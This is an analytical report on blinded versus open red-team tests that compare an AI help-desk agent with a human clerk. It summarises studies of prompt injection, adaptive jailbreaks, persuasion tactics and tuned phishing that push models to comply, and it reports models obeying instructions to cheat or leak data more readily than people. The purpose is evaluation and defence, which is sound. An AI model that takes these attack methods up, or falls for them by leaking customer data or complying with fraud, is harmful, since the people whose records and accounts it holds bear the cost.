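# Should red teamers know whether they are attacking an AI system or a human?

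## What is red teaming, and when might the target be either an AI or a human?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. The name comes from American military simulations during the Cold War, in which the enemy side was red and the home side blue. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the security industry adopted the term for professionals who try to get into a building or computer network while a blue team tries to stop them. AI developers then borrowed it from the security industry. Attacks on AI systems often consist only of text. The red teamer types requests into a chatbot and looks for wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets past the developer's restrictions.

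Most such testing is done only to find out how an AI system fails. When the system is about to take over work that people do now, another question is whether it resists attack better or worse than they do. Testers have to attack both to find out, and what they believe they are attacking may then matter.

This report uses a help desk as its example throughout. Customers write to a company's chat window when they have lost a password or want to track a parcel, and whoever answers can open their records. A human clerk does this work today, but the company is considering giving it to an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools, in this case the customer database and the email system. Before deciding, the company hires red teamers to try to get a particular customer's home address from the clerk and from the agent.

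Criminals already attack both human and AI help desks. In an advisory updated in July 2025, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA describe a group called Scattered Spider that targets large companies and their contracted IT help desks. In the spring of 2026, attackers asked Meta's support chatbot to send a verification code for an Instagram account to an email address that did not belong to the account, and it did. Meta notified at least 20,225 people that attackers had compromised their accounts, according to Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

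Meta told regulators that the chatbot worked as intended and that a separate piece of code had a bug and failed to check the new email address against the one on file. If so, a human clerk using the same tool might have sent the same link, unless the clerk thought to compare the two addresses. The target in a test like this is therefore the clerk or AI agent together with the tools and checks behind them, and a fair comparison gives both the same tools and checks.

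### Measuring how well a target resists

Red teamers need to know whom they are imitating, which a threat model sets out. In a later survey of red-teaming tools, CSET defines a threat model as a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. Its example is a bank testing its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the red team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could persuade an employee to open the vault, it provides personnel files instead, because lockpicks would make the visitor look suspicious. For the help desk, the threat model might be an outsider who knows the customer's name and email address, has access only to the chat window, and is willing to spend an afternoon on the attack.

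*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model for jailbreaking more formally, as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*). The criterion for success is *s*, the distribution of goals the attackers pursue is *D*, and the conditions of the attack, including the attackers' resources and information, are *C*. In the help desk example, *s* is whether the address got out, *D* covers which customers and data the attackers go after, and *C* includes the afternoon, the chat window and whatever the attackers know about who is answering. Whether the attackers know that they face an AI is therefore part of *C*, so telling them changes the threat model even if nothing else changes.

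The usual result of a red-teaming exercise is an attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attackers, that reach the stated goal within a stated budget. Someone has to judge each attempt, and the judge only approximates *s*. For example, the judge may have to decide whether "I see you're still on Mill Lane" gives away an address. The budget may be a number of attempts, hours, money or computing power, and it strongly affects the result. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with twenty attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that writers compare published attack success rates even though some count a single attempt and others the best of many.

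Twenty attempts against an AI agent that starts every chat afresh may be twenty independent chances. A clerk who has already turned away the same odd story three times that afternoon will probably be on guard for the fourth, so twenty attempts are worth less against the clerk. This difference is fair, since a real thief would face it too, but it means the organisers have to decide what to hold equal.

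Robustness is how well a target resists attack. If two targets are attacked equally, the one with the lower attack success rate is more robust. Keeping the attacks equal is the hard part. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that measures three-year survival on the old treatment but two-year survival on the new one. Comparing those numbers is worthless even if each is accurate. Red teamers create a similar mismatch if they spend three hours attacking the AI agent and forty minutes attacking the clerk. This mismatch is harder to spot, because the written time budget may have been an afternoon for each.

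The clerk's result is the human baseline against which the AI agent is measured. Ordinarily, the human and the AI system should work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, followed a similar rule with 24 experienced researchers. At least two attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, and the best human attempt became the baseline. Reports often give much less detail about how the human baseline was obtained. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for AI models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

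Red teaming differs from all of these baselines because red teamers can change their questions based on who is answering, whereas exam questions are the same for everyone.

### When the identity is really in doubt

In most AI red teaming, the attackers know that the target is an AI. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight large language models, at an event whose name made clear that the targets were AI. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends attacking AI customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. One of the tricks used a feature for emailing yourself a chat transcript to send phishing messages from the company's own address. Attackers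 in this kind of work may not know which model they are facing, though, because some competitions hide the models' names.

Red teamers can be unsure whether their target is an AI or a person only if they communicate through a channel that hides the difference, such as text chat, and there is a reason for both to be behind it. The clearest case is a test that compares an AI agent with the worker it would replace. The organisers put both behind the same chat window and choose what to tell the red teamers.

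In other cases, a company may have AI agents answer some chats and clerks answer the rest, depending on the hour or the queue. Customers and thieves do not always know which they have reached.

Sometimes an AI agent answers first and passes difficult cases to a person. CSET's survey lists flagging attackers to human support as a possible defence for an AI assistant with access to company email. The target can then change from an AI to a human during an attack, quite possibly because of the attack, and the attacker may end up trying tricks meant for a machine on a person. Testers of such a service need a log of who wrote each reply so they can tell whether the AI or the person failed when an attack succeeded.

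Whether the target is an AI or a human matters to an attacker partly because only an AI agent is open to prompt injection. This means planting instructions in text that a language model reads, in the hope that the model will follow them. A human would merely find the same text strange. Social engineering, the manipulation of a target through false identity, misplaced trust or pressure, can be tried on either. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested AI agents against social engineering in a simulated environment with more than 30 applications, then added prompt injection. Adding it changed the agents' vulnerability by very different amounts across models, which suggests that resisting persuasion and resisting technical attack are separate abilities. The study had no human targets. Still, an attacker who knows the target is an AI agent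 has reason to try both kinds of attack, while one who knows it is a human can skip prompt injection.

### What "blind" means

Blinding is keeping from someone who takes part in a test a fact that could change what they do or how they judge. In the help-desk test there are four parties from whom the organisers might keep something:

- The attacker, who is not told whether an AI or a clerk is answering.
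- The target. The clerk does not know which chats come from red teamers, and nothing in the AI agent's instructions or test accounts marks a chat as a test.
- The judge, who decides from a transcript whether the address got out, without a label showing who wrote the replies.
- The analyst, who works with results for "A" and "B" and learns which is which after finishing the calculations.

An organiser can do any of these without the others. For example, a judge can easily be given unlabelled transcripts to score, even if the attackers knew what the target was. The dispute is about whether the attackers should know. Here, a blinded test is one in which the organisers do not tell the attackers whether the target is an AI or a human, and an open test is one in which they tell them truthfully. Attackers in a blinded test may still guess correctly.

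Security testers use "blind" in a different sense. In ISECOM's *OSSTMM 3* (2010), a manual of security testing, a "blind" test is one in which the tester starts with no knowledge of the target's defences, assets or channels, while the target knows all about the test in advance. In a "double blind" test, the tester knows equally little and the target gets no advance warning. Coursera's *What Are the Different Types of Penetration Testing?* still uses the terms in much this way. It describes a blind test as one where the tester has the company's name and public information, and a double-blind test as one that also takes place without the knowledge of the staff who handle attacks. These testers know far less than a red teamer attacking the help desk might. That red teamer could know the software, the opening hours and the script for checking a caller's identity, but not whether a human or an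 AI is typing. *OSSTMM 3* uses "reversal" for a test in which the tester knows everything and the target nothing, and says people often call this a red team exercise.

A third meaning appeared in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial at Google DeepMind. An outside evaluator who sends test prompts to a developer risks having them leak into the training of later models, which would spoil the test. A developer who hands over a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) risks losing valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial avoided both risks. Both parties sent their material, encrypted, to a secure enclave, a processor whose memory even the cloud provider cannot read. The test ran inside it, which kept the weights hidden from the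 evaluators and the prompts hidden from Google. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set.

The pilot's secrecy had gaps. Trask and colleagues report that some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection and that a Google service helped to verify the enclave. Everyone involved knew that the target was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so the pilot has no bearing on whether attackers should know if their target is an AI or a human.

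### Two worries

One argument for blinding red teamers is that they may try harder against one target if they know which it is. They may spend longer attacking an AI agent because they have jailbreaks ready and enjoy using them, but give up early on a human clerk because they feel bad about lying to someone at work. If the AI agent then leaks the address in 30% of attempts and the clerk in 10%, the company cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the targets and how much from the attackers. The bias could also run the other way if attackers think arguing with an AI is hopeless and save their best stories for the clerk.

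One argument against withholding the target's identity is that it may make red teamers less effective than real attackers. The people who went after Instagram accounts knew they were dealing with an AI. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for tricking Meta's "AI support assistant" were circulating on Telegram as attackers defaced the account of the Obama White House. Security testers have long distrusted uninformed attacks. In *Penetration Testing Scheduling*, a message sent to a testers' mailing list from an ISECOM address, Herzog (2008) held that a thorough test has an informed tester and an unaware target. He considered an uninformed tester and an aware target the worst combination, since it mostly measures the tester's skill. The ISECOM manual likewise ranks the blind test lowest for thoroughness. Both were concerned with testers who know little about the target's defences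 and systems in general, so their judgment applies only partly to a red teamer who lacks a single fact. That fact is still important, because a red teamer without it may split their time between sad stories meant for a human and hidden instructions meant for an AI, while a well-informed thief could spend all of it on the attack that suits the target.

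## What does a blinded test measure that an open test does not?

Red teamers who split their attempts between tricks for machines and stories for people are probably less effective against both targets. The loss is probably not the same for each, and any difference changes how the two targets compare.

We write Y(true identity, stated identity) for the share of attackers who get the customer's address. The true identity is AI or human. The stated identity is what the organisers tell the attackers, either "AI", "human" or nothing. For example, Y(AI, nothing) is the attack success rate against the AI agent in a blinded test.

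Medical statisticians write trial results in the same way. *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) describes the outcome of a vaccine trial as depending on both what the syringe contained and what the participant is told about it, which may be that it was the vaccine, that it was not, or nothing. A blinded trial compares vaccine and placebo among people who are not told which they received, which isolates what the vaccine does to the body. Outside the trial, people know whether they have been vaccinated, and some who have may meet more people and catch the disease that way. Stensrud and colleagues call the combined effect of the vaccine and this change in behavior the total effect, and consider it relevant to vaccine policy.

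For the help desk, the two comparisons are:

open gap = Y(AI, "AI") − Y(human, "human")

blinded gap = Y(AI, nothing) − Y(human, nothing)

Call the change in success when attackers learn the truth the effect of telling. Against the AI agent it is Y(AI, "AI") − Y(AI, nothing), and against the clerk it is Y(human, "human") − Y(human, nothing). Then:

open gap = blinded gap + effect of telling on attacks against the AI − effect of telling on attacks against the human

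This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any attackers and any targets. The two gaps are equal when telling attackers which target they face helps them as much against one target as the other, even if it helps them a lot.

### A worked example

Suppose the red teamers have two kinds of attack. Persuasion gets the address from the AI agent 10% of the time and from the clerk 15% of the time. Machine-specific tricks, such as prompt injection, work on the agent 30% of the time and never on the clerk. Each attacker has ten independent attempts and divides them between the two kinds of attack based on what the organisers say about the target.

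| Attackers hear | Their ten attempts | At least one success against the AI agent | At least one success against the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 2 persuasion, 8 tricks | 95% | 28% |
| "Human" | 10 persuasion | 65% | 80% |
| Nothing | 6 persuasion, 4 tricks | 87% | 62% |

Each success rate is one minus the probability that all ten attempts fail. Attackers who know they face an AI fail every time with probability 0.9² × 0.7⁸, about 5%, so about 95% succeed at least once. The clerk resists all ten attempts at persuasion with probability 0.85¹⁰, about 20%, so the success rate against the clerk is about 80%.

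In an open test, attacks succeed 95% of the time against the agent and 80% against the clerk, a gap of 15 points. In a blinded test, the rates are 87% and 62% (bottom row), a gap of 25. Blinding makes both targets look safer, lowering the success rate by 8 points against the agent and 18 against the clerk. The drop is larger for the clerk because four of every ten blinded attempts on the clerk could never have worked. Both targets received the same treatment, but the comparison is fair only if a thief would have wasted those attempts too.

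These numbers are invented, and others would move the gap the other way. If blinded attackers assume that a person is probably typing and risk only one trick in ten attempts, they succeed against the agent 73% of the time and against the clerk 77% of the time, which makes the clerk look like the weaker target. A larger budget shrinks both gaps. With thirty attempts in the original proportions, nearly every attacker succeeds against both targets, so the open gap falls to about 1 point and the blinded gap to about 5.

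The assumption most likely to fail is that attempts are independent. Suppose half of all clerks never give in to persuasion and the other half give in 30% of the time. The average is still 15%, but ten attempts now succeed at least once in 49% of tests, compared with 80% if every clerk gave in 15% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in two Llama 2 chat models when they varied how randomly the models picked words. The success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because more random settings gave a small chance of success to requests that previously had none. A tester who reports only best-of-ten figures could therefore mistake a difference in how success rates vary across targets or requests for a difference in robustness.

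### What people believe when nobody tells them

Attackers who aren't told whether their target is an AI system or a human still guess, and the result depends on their guess. A farming experiment shows how much such beliefs can matter. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, ran an open trial and a double-blind trial in rural Tanzania, giving farmers either modern or traditional cowpea seed. Berk Özler discussed an early version in the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*. Farmers who knew which seed they had harvested 9.9 kg from modern seed and 7.2 kg from traditional seed, a gap of 2.7 kg. Farmers who did not know harvested 9.9 kg and 9.4 kg, a gap of 0.5 kg. Knowing the seed type made no difference to harvests from modern seed, but farmers with traditional seed harvested 2.2 kg less when they knew, perhaps because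 they put less work into a crop they thought ordinary.

Özler was not convinced, partly because many of the blinded farmers probably concluded that their seed was modern. Sellers in the local market treat modern seed with a purple powder, and the experimenters had put the same powder on the traditional seed. More than half of the households also seem to have harvested nothing from the seed, and the analysis left them out. When Özler counted them as zeros, modern seed yielded 4.6 kg in the open trial and 4.2 kg in the blinded trial, while traditional seed yielded 3.5 kg in both. This removed the loss among farmers with traditional seed and left a small gain from knowing that the seed was modern.

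Both problems could arise at the help desk. Red teamers who usually break chatbots may assume any unlabelled chat window is a chatbot. The results of a blinded test would then move closer to the top row of the table, where only 28% of attackers succeed against the clerk because each makes only two attempts at persuasion. If some attackers lose interest in the clerk and leave, dropping them from the count would bias the result, as dropping the failed harvests did.

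### Working out one result from the other

A company can't calculate the result of an open test from a blinded one without further assumptions, as Amador, Hudgens and Schwartz (2026) show in *Causal Effects in Blinded Trials*. One of their examples is a blinded trial of dental treatments in New York schools. Tooth decay stopped in 56% of the children who got the new treatment and 46% of those who got the standard one, a blinded effect of 10 percentage points. Without further assumptions, the effect among children who knew their treatment could be anything from −100 to +100 points. An open trial likewise puts no limits on the blinded effect without further assumptions.

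Assumptions narrow the range, but sometimes not enough. Suppose the help-desk company has blinded success rates of 87% against the agent and 62% against the clerk, and assumes that telling attackers the truth never makes them less successful. The open rates then lie between 87% and 100% for the agent and between 62% and 100% for the clerk. The open gap, agent minus clerk, could be anything from −13 to +38 points, so the company still does not know which target is more robust against informed attackers. The assumption may also be false, because attackers who learn that a person is answering may give up early.

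Stensrud and colleagues suggest another method, asking blinded participants what they think they received. Participants who believe they had the vaccine can stand in for people who know they had it, provided that nothing else links belief to outcome after the analyst adjusts for measured differences between participants. This condition would often fail with red teamers, because skilled attackers are more likely both to guess correctly what they face and to get the address whatever they guess.

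### Two quantities

A blinded test estimates how susceptible each target is to the same stream of attacks, while an open test estimates how well each target resists an adversary who knows what it is. Medicine has a related distinction. According to the James Lind Library's *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials*, Schwartz and Lellouch coined the terms in 1967 for two kinds of clinical trial: "explanatory" trials, which are for understanding how a treatment might work, and "pragmatic" trials, which are for informing real decisions. A blinded red-teaming test is closer to an explanatory trial because it keeps the attacks the same while the target changes.

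How susceptible the agent and the clerk are to the same stream of attacks depends heavily on which attacks it contains. Of the streams in the table above, the agent is by far the weaker target against the one in the top row, while the clerk is weaker against the all-persuasion stream. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provides evidence that the origin of the attacks matters too. It describes a public contest with more than 400 participants, 250,000 attempts and 13 AI models. Attacks that worked on robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A set of attacks collected on a weak model would therefore exaggerate the gap between it and a robust model.

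In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities on the same AI agents, which had different combinations of defences against prompt injection. They first tested every combination against the same fixed attacks, and the three they later studied most closely let through 0.0% to 0.4%. They then wrote attacks for each of the three, knowing which defences it used and in what order, and 8% to 11% succeeded. A combination that had stopped every fixed attack did worst, at 11%, but with 100 runs per combination, a three-point difference may be chance. They write that the two settings "measure different questions".

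In a live test with blinded attackers, the AI and the human receive the same stream of attacks only at the start, because attackers react to the replies. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "adaptive" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers use it for attackers who know the defence, and security researchers use it for attackers who revise their attack by trial and error. Blinding removes some of the attackers' knowledge but still lets them learn by trial and error. Suppose the blinded attackers in the worked example open with two machine tricks and can tell from the replies who is answering. They then choose their remaining eight attempts well, and succeed 95% of the time against the agent and 73% against the clerk. Blinding has lowered their success rate against the clerk by 7 points but has not changed it against the agent.

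### The case for informed attackers

Security researchers have a long-standing reason to prefer the open test. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must stay safe even if the enemy steals it. Only the key, which is easy to change, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

Whether an AI or a person answers the chat is part of the system in Kerckhoffs's sense. Any customer can find out, and the company cannot change it overnight as it can a leaked password. If the AI agent resists only attackers who do not realise it is an AI, it will be secure only until someone tells them. On this view, a blinded test overstates the agent's security because it counts a secret the company cannot keep as part of the defence.

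Recent work on AI defences strengthens the argument. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, and ran it with plenty of computing power. Their automated methods proposed an attack, scored the target's response and used the score to improve the next attempt. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence that had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks let through 96% of the new ones.

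These gains came from computing power and repeated attempts as well as from knowledge. Nasr and colleagues measured the effect of knowledge separately for one defence, MELON, which runs the AI agent a second time on a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. An automated attacker that did not know about this succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew exactly how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time. The effect of telling, as defined above, was therefore 19 points. But this is the effect of knowing a defence's design, and both attackers were built to attack an AI, so we can't assume the figure applies to a red teamer who does not know whether the target is an AI or a clerk. That red teamer lacks a more basic fact, which could reduce their success rate by more, but they might also discover it within a few messages.

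Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants saw the models under pseudonyms and did not know which defences, if any, were in place. Even so, at least one participant succeeded at each challenge. Withholding information evidently does not protect a target from a large enough crowd, which is consistent with the worked example, where both gaps shrink as the number of attempts grows. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving human red teamers the details of any defence, to test against the strongest threat.

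Later work mostly points the same way. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), protective filters that kept the success rate of fixed jailbreaks near zero failed in about one episode in three once the attacker could adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a counterexample. It tested Progent, a system that checks an agent's actions against a policy from outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack written specially for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The special attack may have been poor, but knowing the target should also help less when a defence removes the attacker's route altogether. For example, if the help-desk software shows nobody the address until the customer has entered a code, knowing whether a person or an AI is typing hardly helps the thief.

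### The reply: equal skill and effort

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence holds. A stronger attacker is always better for that purpose, because one reliable attack is enough to show that a defence fails. A company choosing between an AI agent and a clerk instead needs to know the difference between attackers' success rates against each. If the attackers become stronger against only one target, that difference becomes less accurate, even though one of the rates may be closer to the truth.

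Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable from one defence to another. In their human contest, 23.8% of submissions against one of Google's Gemini models succeeded with a detector called PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it. This is more likely because different people took part, or because they tried harder, than because the detector made the model easier to attack. They note that participants put varying effort into different scenarios, and say that an equal number of attempts on each would have given a more reliable comparison.

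Attacks tailored to different defences can also differ in quality. Chen and colleagues wrote a set of attacks for each of three combinations of defences, then replayed all three sets on an agent with no defences. The set written for the combination that performed worst succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 18% and 14% for the other two. That combination may therefore have performed worst partly because it faced better attacks.

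The effect of telling attackers at the help desk what their target is likewise has two parts. Informed attackers choose attacks that suit the target, as a thief would, but they may also work harder on one target than on the other, which a thief might not do. Suppose that attackers who know they are deceiving a clerk give up after five attempts. Their success rate falls from 80% to 56%, and the open gap grows from 15 points to 40. The blinded gap of 25 points would then be closer than the open gap to the 15 points that informed attackers would have found if they had been equally persistent with both targets.

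Blinding is useful when effort is hard to control, because attackers cannot go easy on the clerk if they do not know which chats are the clerk's. In an open test, organisers can reduce this problem by requiring the same number of attempts against each target, but they cannot make attackers take the same care. Neither design makes skill equal, since a team of jailbreak specialists will be better at tricking machines than at deceiving people, whatever the organisers tell them.

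### What would a thief know?

Which quantity the company needs depends on the decision it has to make. If it is going to replace its clerks with an AI agent and label the chat window "AI assistant", thieves will soon know they are dealing with an AI, just as they now know they are dealing with people. The attacker is informed in both situations, so the company needs the open gap. Özler similarly argued that no policymaker would hand out cowpea seed without saying what it was, so the open trial gives the figure a policymaker needs. He added that anyone applying the result elsewhere, among farmers with different beliefs, would need to know how much came from the seed and how much from the effort.

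A blinded test is more realistic if the company plans to keep both AI agents and human clerks answering under the same name. A thief who opens a chat then does not know which will reply, but may know the odds. If nine chats in ten go to an AI, a sensible thief will start with tricks that work on machines, and red teamers who assume an even chance will start differently. Özler mentions trIal designs in which researchers vary the probability of getting the treatment and tell participants that probability. The help-desk company could likewise tell its red teamers that nine chats in ten go to an AI, without saying which ones.

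## Do the same attacks work on AI systems and on people?

How much blinding lowers an attacker's success rate depends on whether the same attack works best on both AI systems and people. Suppose one story gets the address from the AI agent 60% of the time and from the clerk 20% of the time, and every other attack does worse on both. An attacker should then tell that story to either target, so knowing which one is answering would not help, even though the story works three times as often on the agent. Blinding lowers the success rate much more when the best attack on one target works poorly on the other, because attackers then have to split their attempts between different attacks.

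Experiments that give people and AI systems the same test usually report which of them falls for a trick more often. Far fewer can show whether the same tricks work best against both, which is more useful for deciding whether red teamers should know which they are attacking.

### Tricks tried on both

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI agents cope with dark patterns, which are website designs that manipulate users into doing something they did not intend. The study inserted 123 dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites, then gave 29 people and five AI agents ordinary tasks, such as ordering food or booking a hotel. The people believed they were in a simulated shopping study, and 25 of them thought the inserted designs were part of the original websites. People avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no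 detectable difference overall.

| Design | Avoided by people | Avoided by the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading prominence for one option | 100% | 95–100% |
| Forced extra step, such as creating an account | 92% | 83–92% |
| Fake reviews or popularity | 91% | 93–94% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 66–100% |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85% | 83–97% |
| Advertisement disguised as a button | 60% | 45–84% |
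| Confusing wording, such as double negatives | 47% | 34–52% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden costs or conditions | 18% | 8–15% |

The designs that worked on people also worked on agents. A red teamer choosing from this list would start by hiding the costs in either case, so they would lose almost nothing by not knowing whether the user was a person or an agent. But each figure comes from only a few dozen trials, and the human participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so real differences may have gone unnoticed.

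The widest gaps were between agents. The two agents that saw only a picture of the page avoided pop-ups 66% of the time. The other three avoided them at least 93% of the time. They also read the page's underlying code, which probably made a faint close button easier to find. The picture-only agents did better than the others with disguised advertisements, perhaps because the others' software left the word "Advertisement" out of its label for the fake button.

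*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tested gentler influences. In its game, a player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to uncover the hidden values first. People chose a particular basket 51% of the time when the game did not single it out, and 88% of the time when it was the default. Several of the fourteen language models accepted the default 99% or 100% of the time. Accepting the default was often sensible, so a random suggestion is a better test of suggestibility. When the game suggested a randomly picked basket at the start, people took it 35% of the time, and eight of the models took it significantly more often.

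This result supports the common claim that models are more suggestible than people, but only for the weaker models. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on any of these nudges. Their resistance also cost money. At its minimum reasoning setting, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time, and the next setting up cost nearly 30 times as much. A company that runs its help desk on a cheap model, or on a strong one with little reasoning, may therefore get an agent that is easier to steer than its human staff. The human figures came from an earlier experiment with the same game, and the models played a text version.

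People and models differ most when someone asks them outright to do wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, with more money for higher numbers. The agents were 975 other people and, separately, four language models from 2023 and 2024. A further experiment used tax declarations instead of dice. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment.

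Köbis and colleagues tested whether the gap came from people wording their instructions differently for machines. They gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, without saying whom the writer had in mind. The models still obeyed and many of the people still refused, so the difference lay in the agents, at least for plain instructions. An attack on a help desk differs from these experiments because the thief is a stranger rather than the agent's employer, and the company will have told the agent not to give out addresses. In the experiments, an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the instructions, reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

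For red teamers attacking an AI agent with weak instructions, simply asking for what they want is probably a sensible first move. With a clerk, it may make later attempts harder, because a clerk who has just refused an improper request has a reason to distrust the next one.

### Human persuasion, used on models

The psychologist Robert Cialdini is known for principles that make people more likely to say yes, including deference to authority, scarcity and consistency with earlier commitments. He and his colleagues tested seven of them on language models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro et al., 2026). In a preliminary study with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, the principles raised compliance with objectionable requests from 33.4% to 72.1%.

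The main study used three newer models that reason before answering, and asked for help making six regulated drugs. The prompts came in pairs of similar length and tone, of which only one used the principle. With 500 conversations for every combination of model, drug, principle and prompt type, there were 126,000 conversations in all. The principles raised compliance, including partial compliance, from 35.3% to 51.3%. (The 35.3% is not a typical rate, because the study deliberately used drugs that the models neither always refused nor always agreed to help with.)

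Getting the model to agree to a milder request first, a tactic called commitment, raised compliance by 36 points. Praise raised it by 7. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the tactics by these figures, because the effect depended heavily on the wording of each prompt. The study also had no human targets, so it shows that tactics known to work on people can work on models, but not whether the same tactics work best on both.

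The tactics sometimes needed rewording for a machine. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance fell sharply when newer models detected a persuasion tactic. To create time pressure without being noticed, they hid a countdown to a scheduled reboot in a long list of dull technical details. They also found that mentioning a survey of people made models more likely to comply, but mentioning a survey of AIs had no effect. A reboot countdown would mean nothing to a clerk, so an attacker who doesn't know which kind of target they face may have to choose between a version written for people and one written for machines, even when the same principle works on both.

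### Frauds written for people, tried on agents

Scripts taken from real frauds are closer to what a help desk faces. The simulated environment mentioned earlier, with more than 30 applications, contains 320 scripts that He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, based on documented fraud cases and checked with anti-fraud specialists. Another AI played the fraudster, who might pose as a relative in trouble and ask for a small sum before a large one. The attacks' success rates ranged from 16.9% to 84.3% across the eleven models tested in Chinese, and from 38.8% to 94.4% across the ten tested in English.

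The source of the scripts seems to have mattered. When He and colleagues had AI models write them, the success rate against the weakest target fell from 84.3% to 31.3% at best. The AI-written scripts demanded unrealistic amounts without building up to them, mentioned things that were not in the victim's records, and gave the victim little emotional reason to help. Those faults would probably spoil a fraud against a person too, which suggests that skill at deceiving people carries over to AI systems. This evidence is indirect because none of the targets were people.

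Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, found similar results with web pages. They built pages that used false urgency, forged identities, promised rewards and similar lures, again drawing on Cialdini's principles. Five automated browsing systems, all running GPT-4o, did what the attacker wanted 67.5% of the time on average.

A search found no experiment that sent the same phishing emails to office workers and to AI agents. The closest evidence is a comparison across separate studies. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) notes that people fall for about 9% to 20% of simulated phishing emails, and that AI email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. But the emails were different, and the 97% comes from agents whose instructions had been chosen to make them fail, so the two figures don't show how an ordinary agent would compare with an ordinary worker.

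Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested phishing emails on six AI email agents but not on people. They first used emails from public collections, some about twenty years old, and the agents caught every one. They then had an AI write new emails, watch how a particular agent handled them, and revise its own writing instructions, keeping a revision only if it made the emails more effective. They rejected emails that looked unnatural or contained commands aimed at an AI, so the remaining emails could plausibly have been sent to a person. Four of the six agents did much worse against emails tuned to them.

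The emails that went undetected tended to read like the next step in work already under way, such as a colleague asking for a missing detail before a deadline. Appeals to authority or urgency more often gave an email away. When Tan and colleagues rewrote their general-purpose emails to rely on authority and urgency, both agents they tested caught all of them. Fraudsters use these appeals on people, and so do the *SEA* scripts.

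This seems to conflict with the drug study, where authority raised compliance by 10 points and time pressure by 9, but the settings differ. An agent sorting email probably checks for the usual signs of phishing, while a chatbot answering a chemistry question may not. A help-desk agent could resemble either, depending on whether its instructions warn about fraud. Gradual commitment worked well in both studies and is an old technique for persuading people, so it would be a reasonable choice for a red teamer who does not know whether an AI or a human is answering.

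### Where the overlap ends

Some influences affect only machines, or are meant to. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, by Frey and Ethayarajh, defines "mecha-nudging" as subtle changes that steer AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. But attacks aimed at machines can also work on people. The project page for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which software repeatedly edited pictures to make AI models prefer them. People also preferred the edited pictures.

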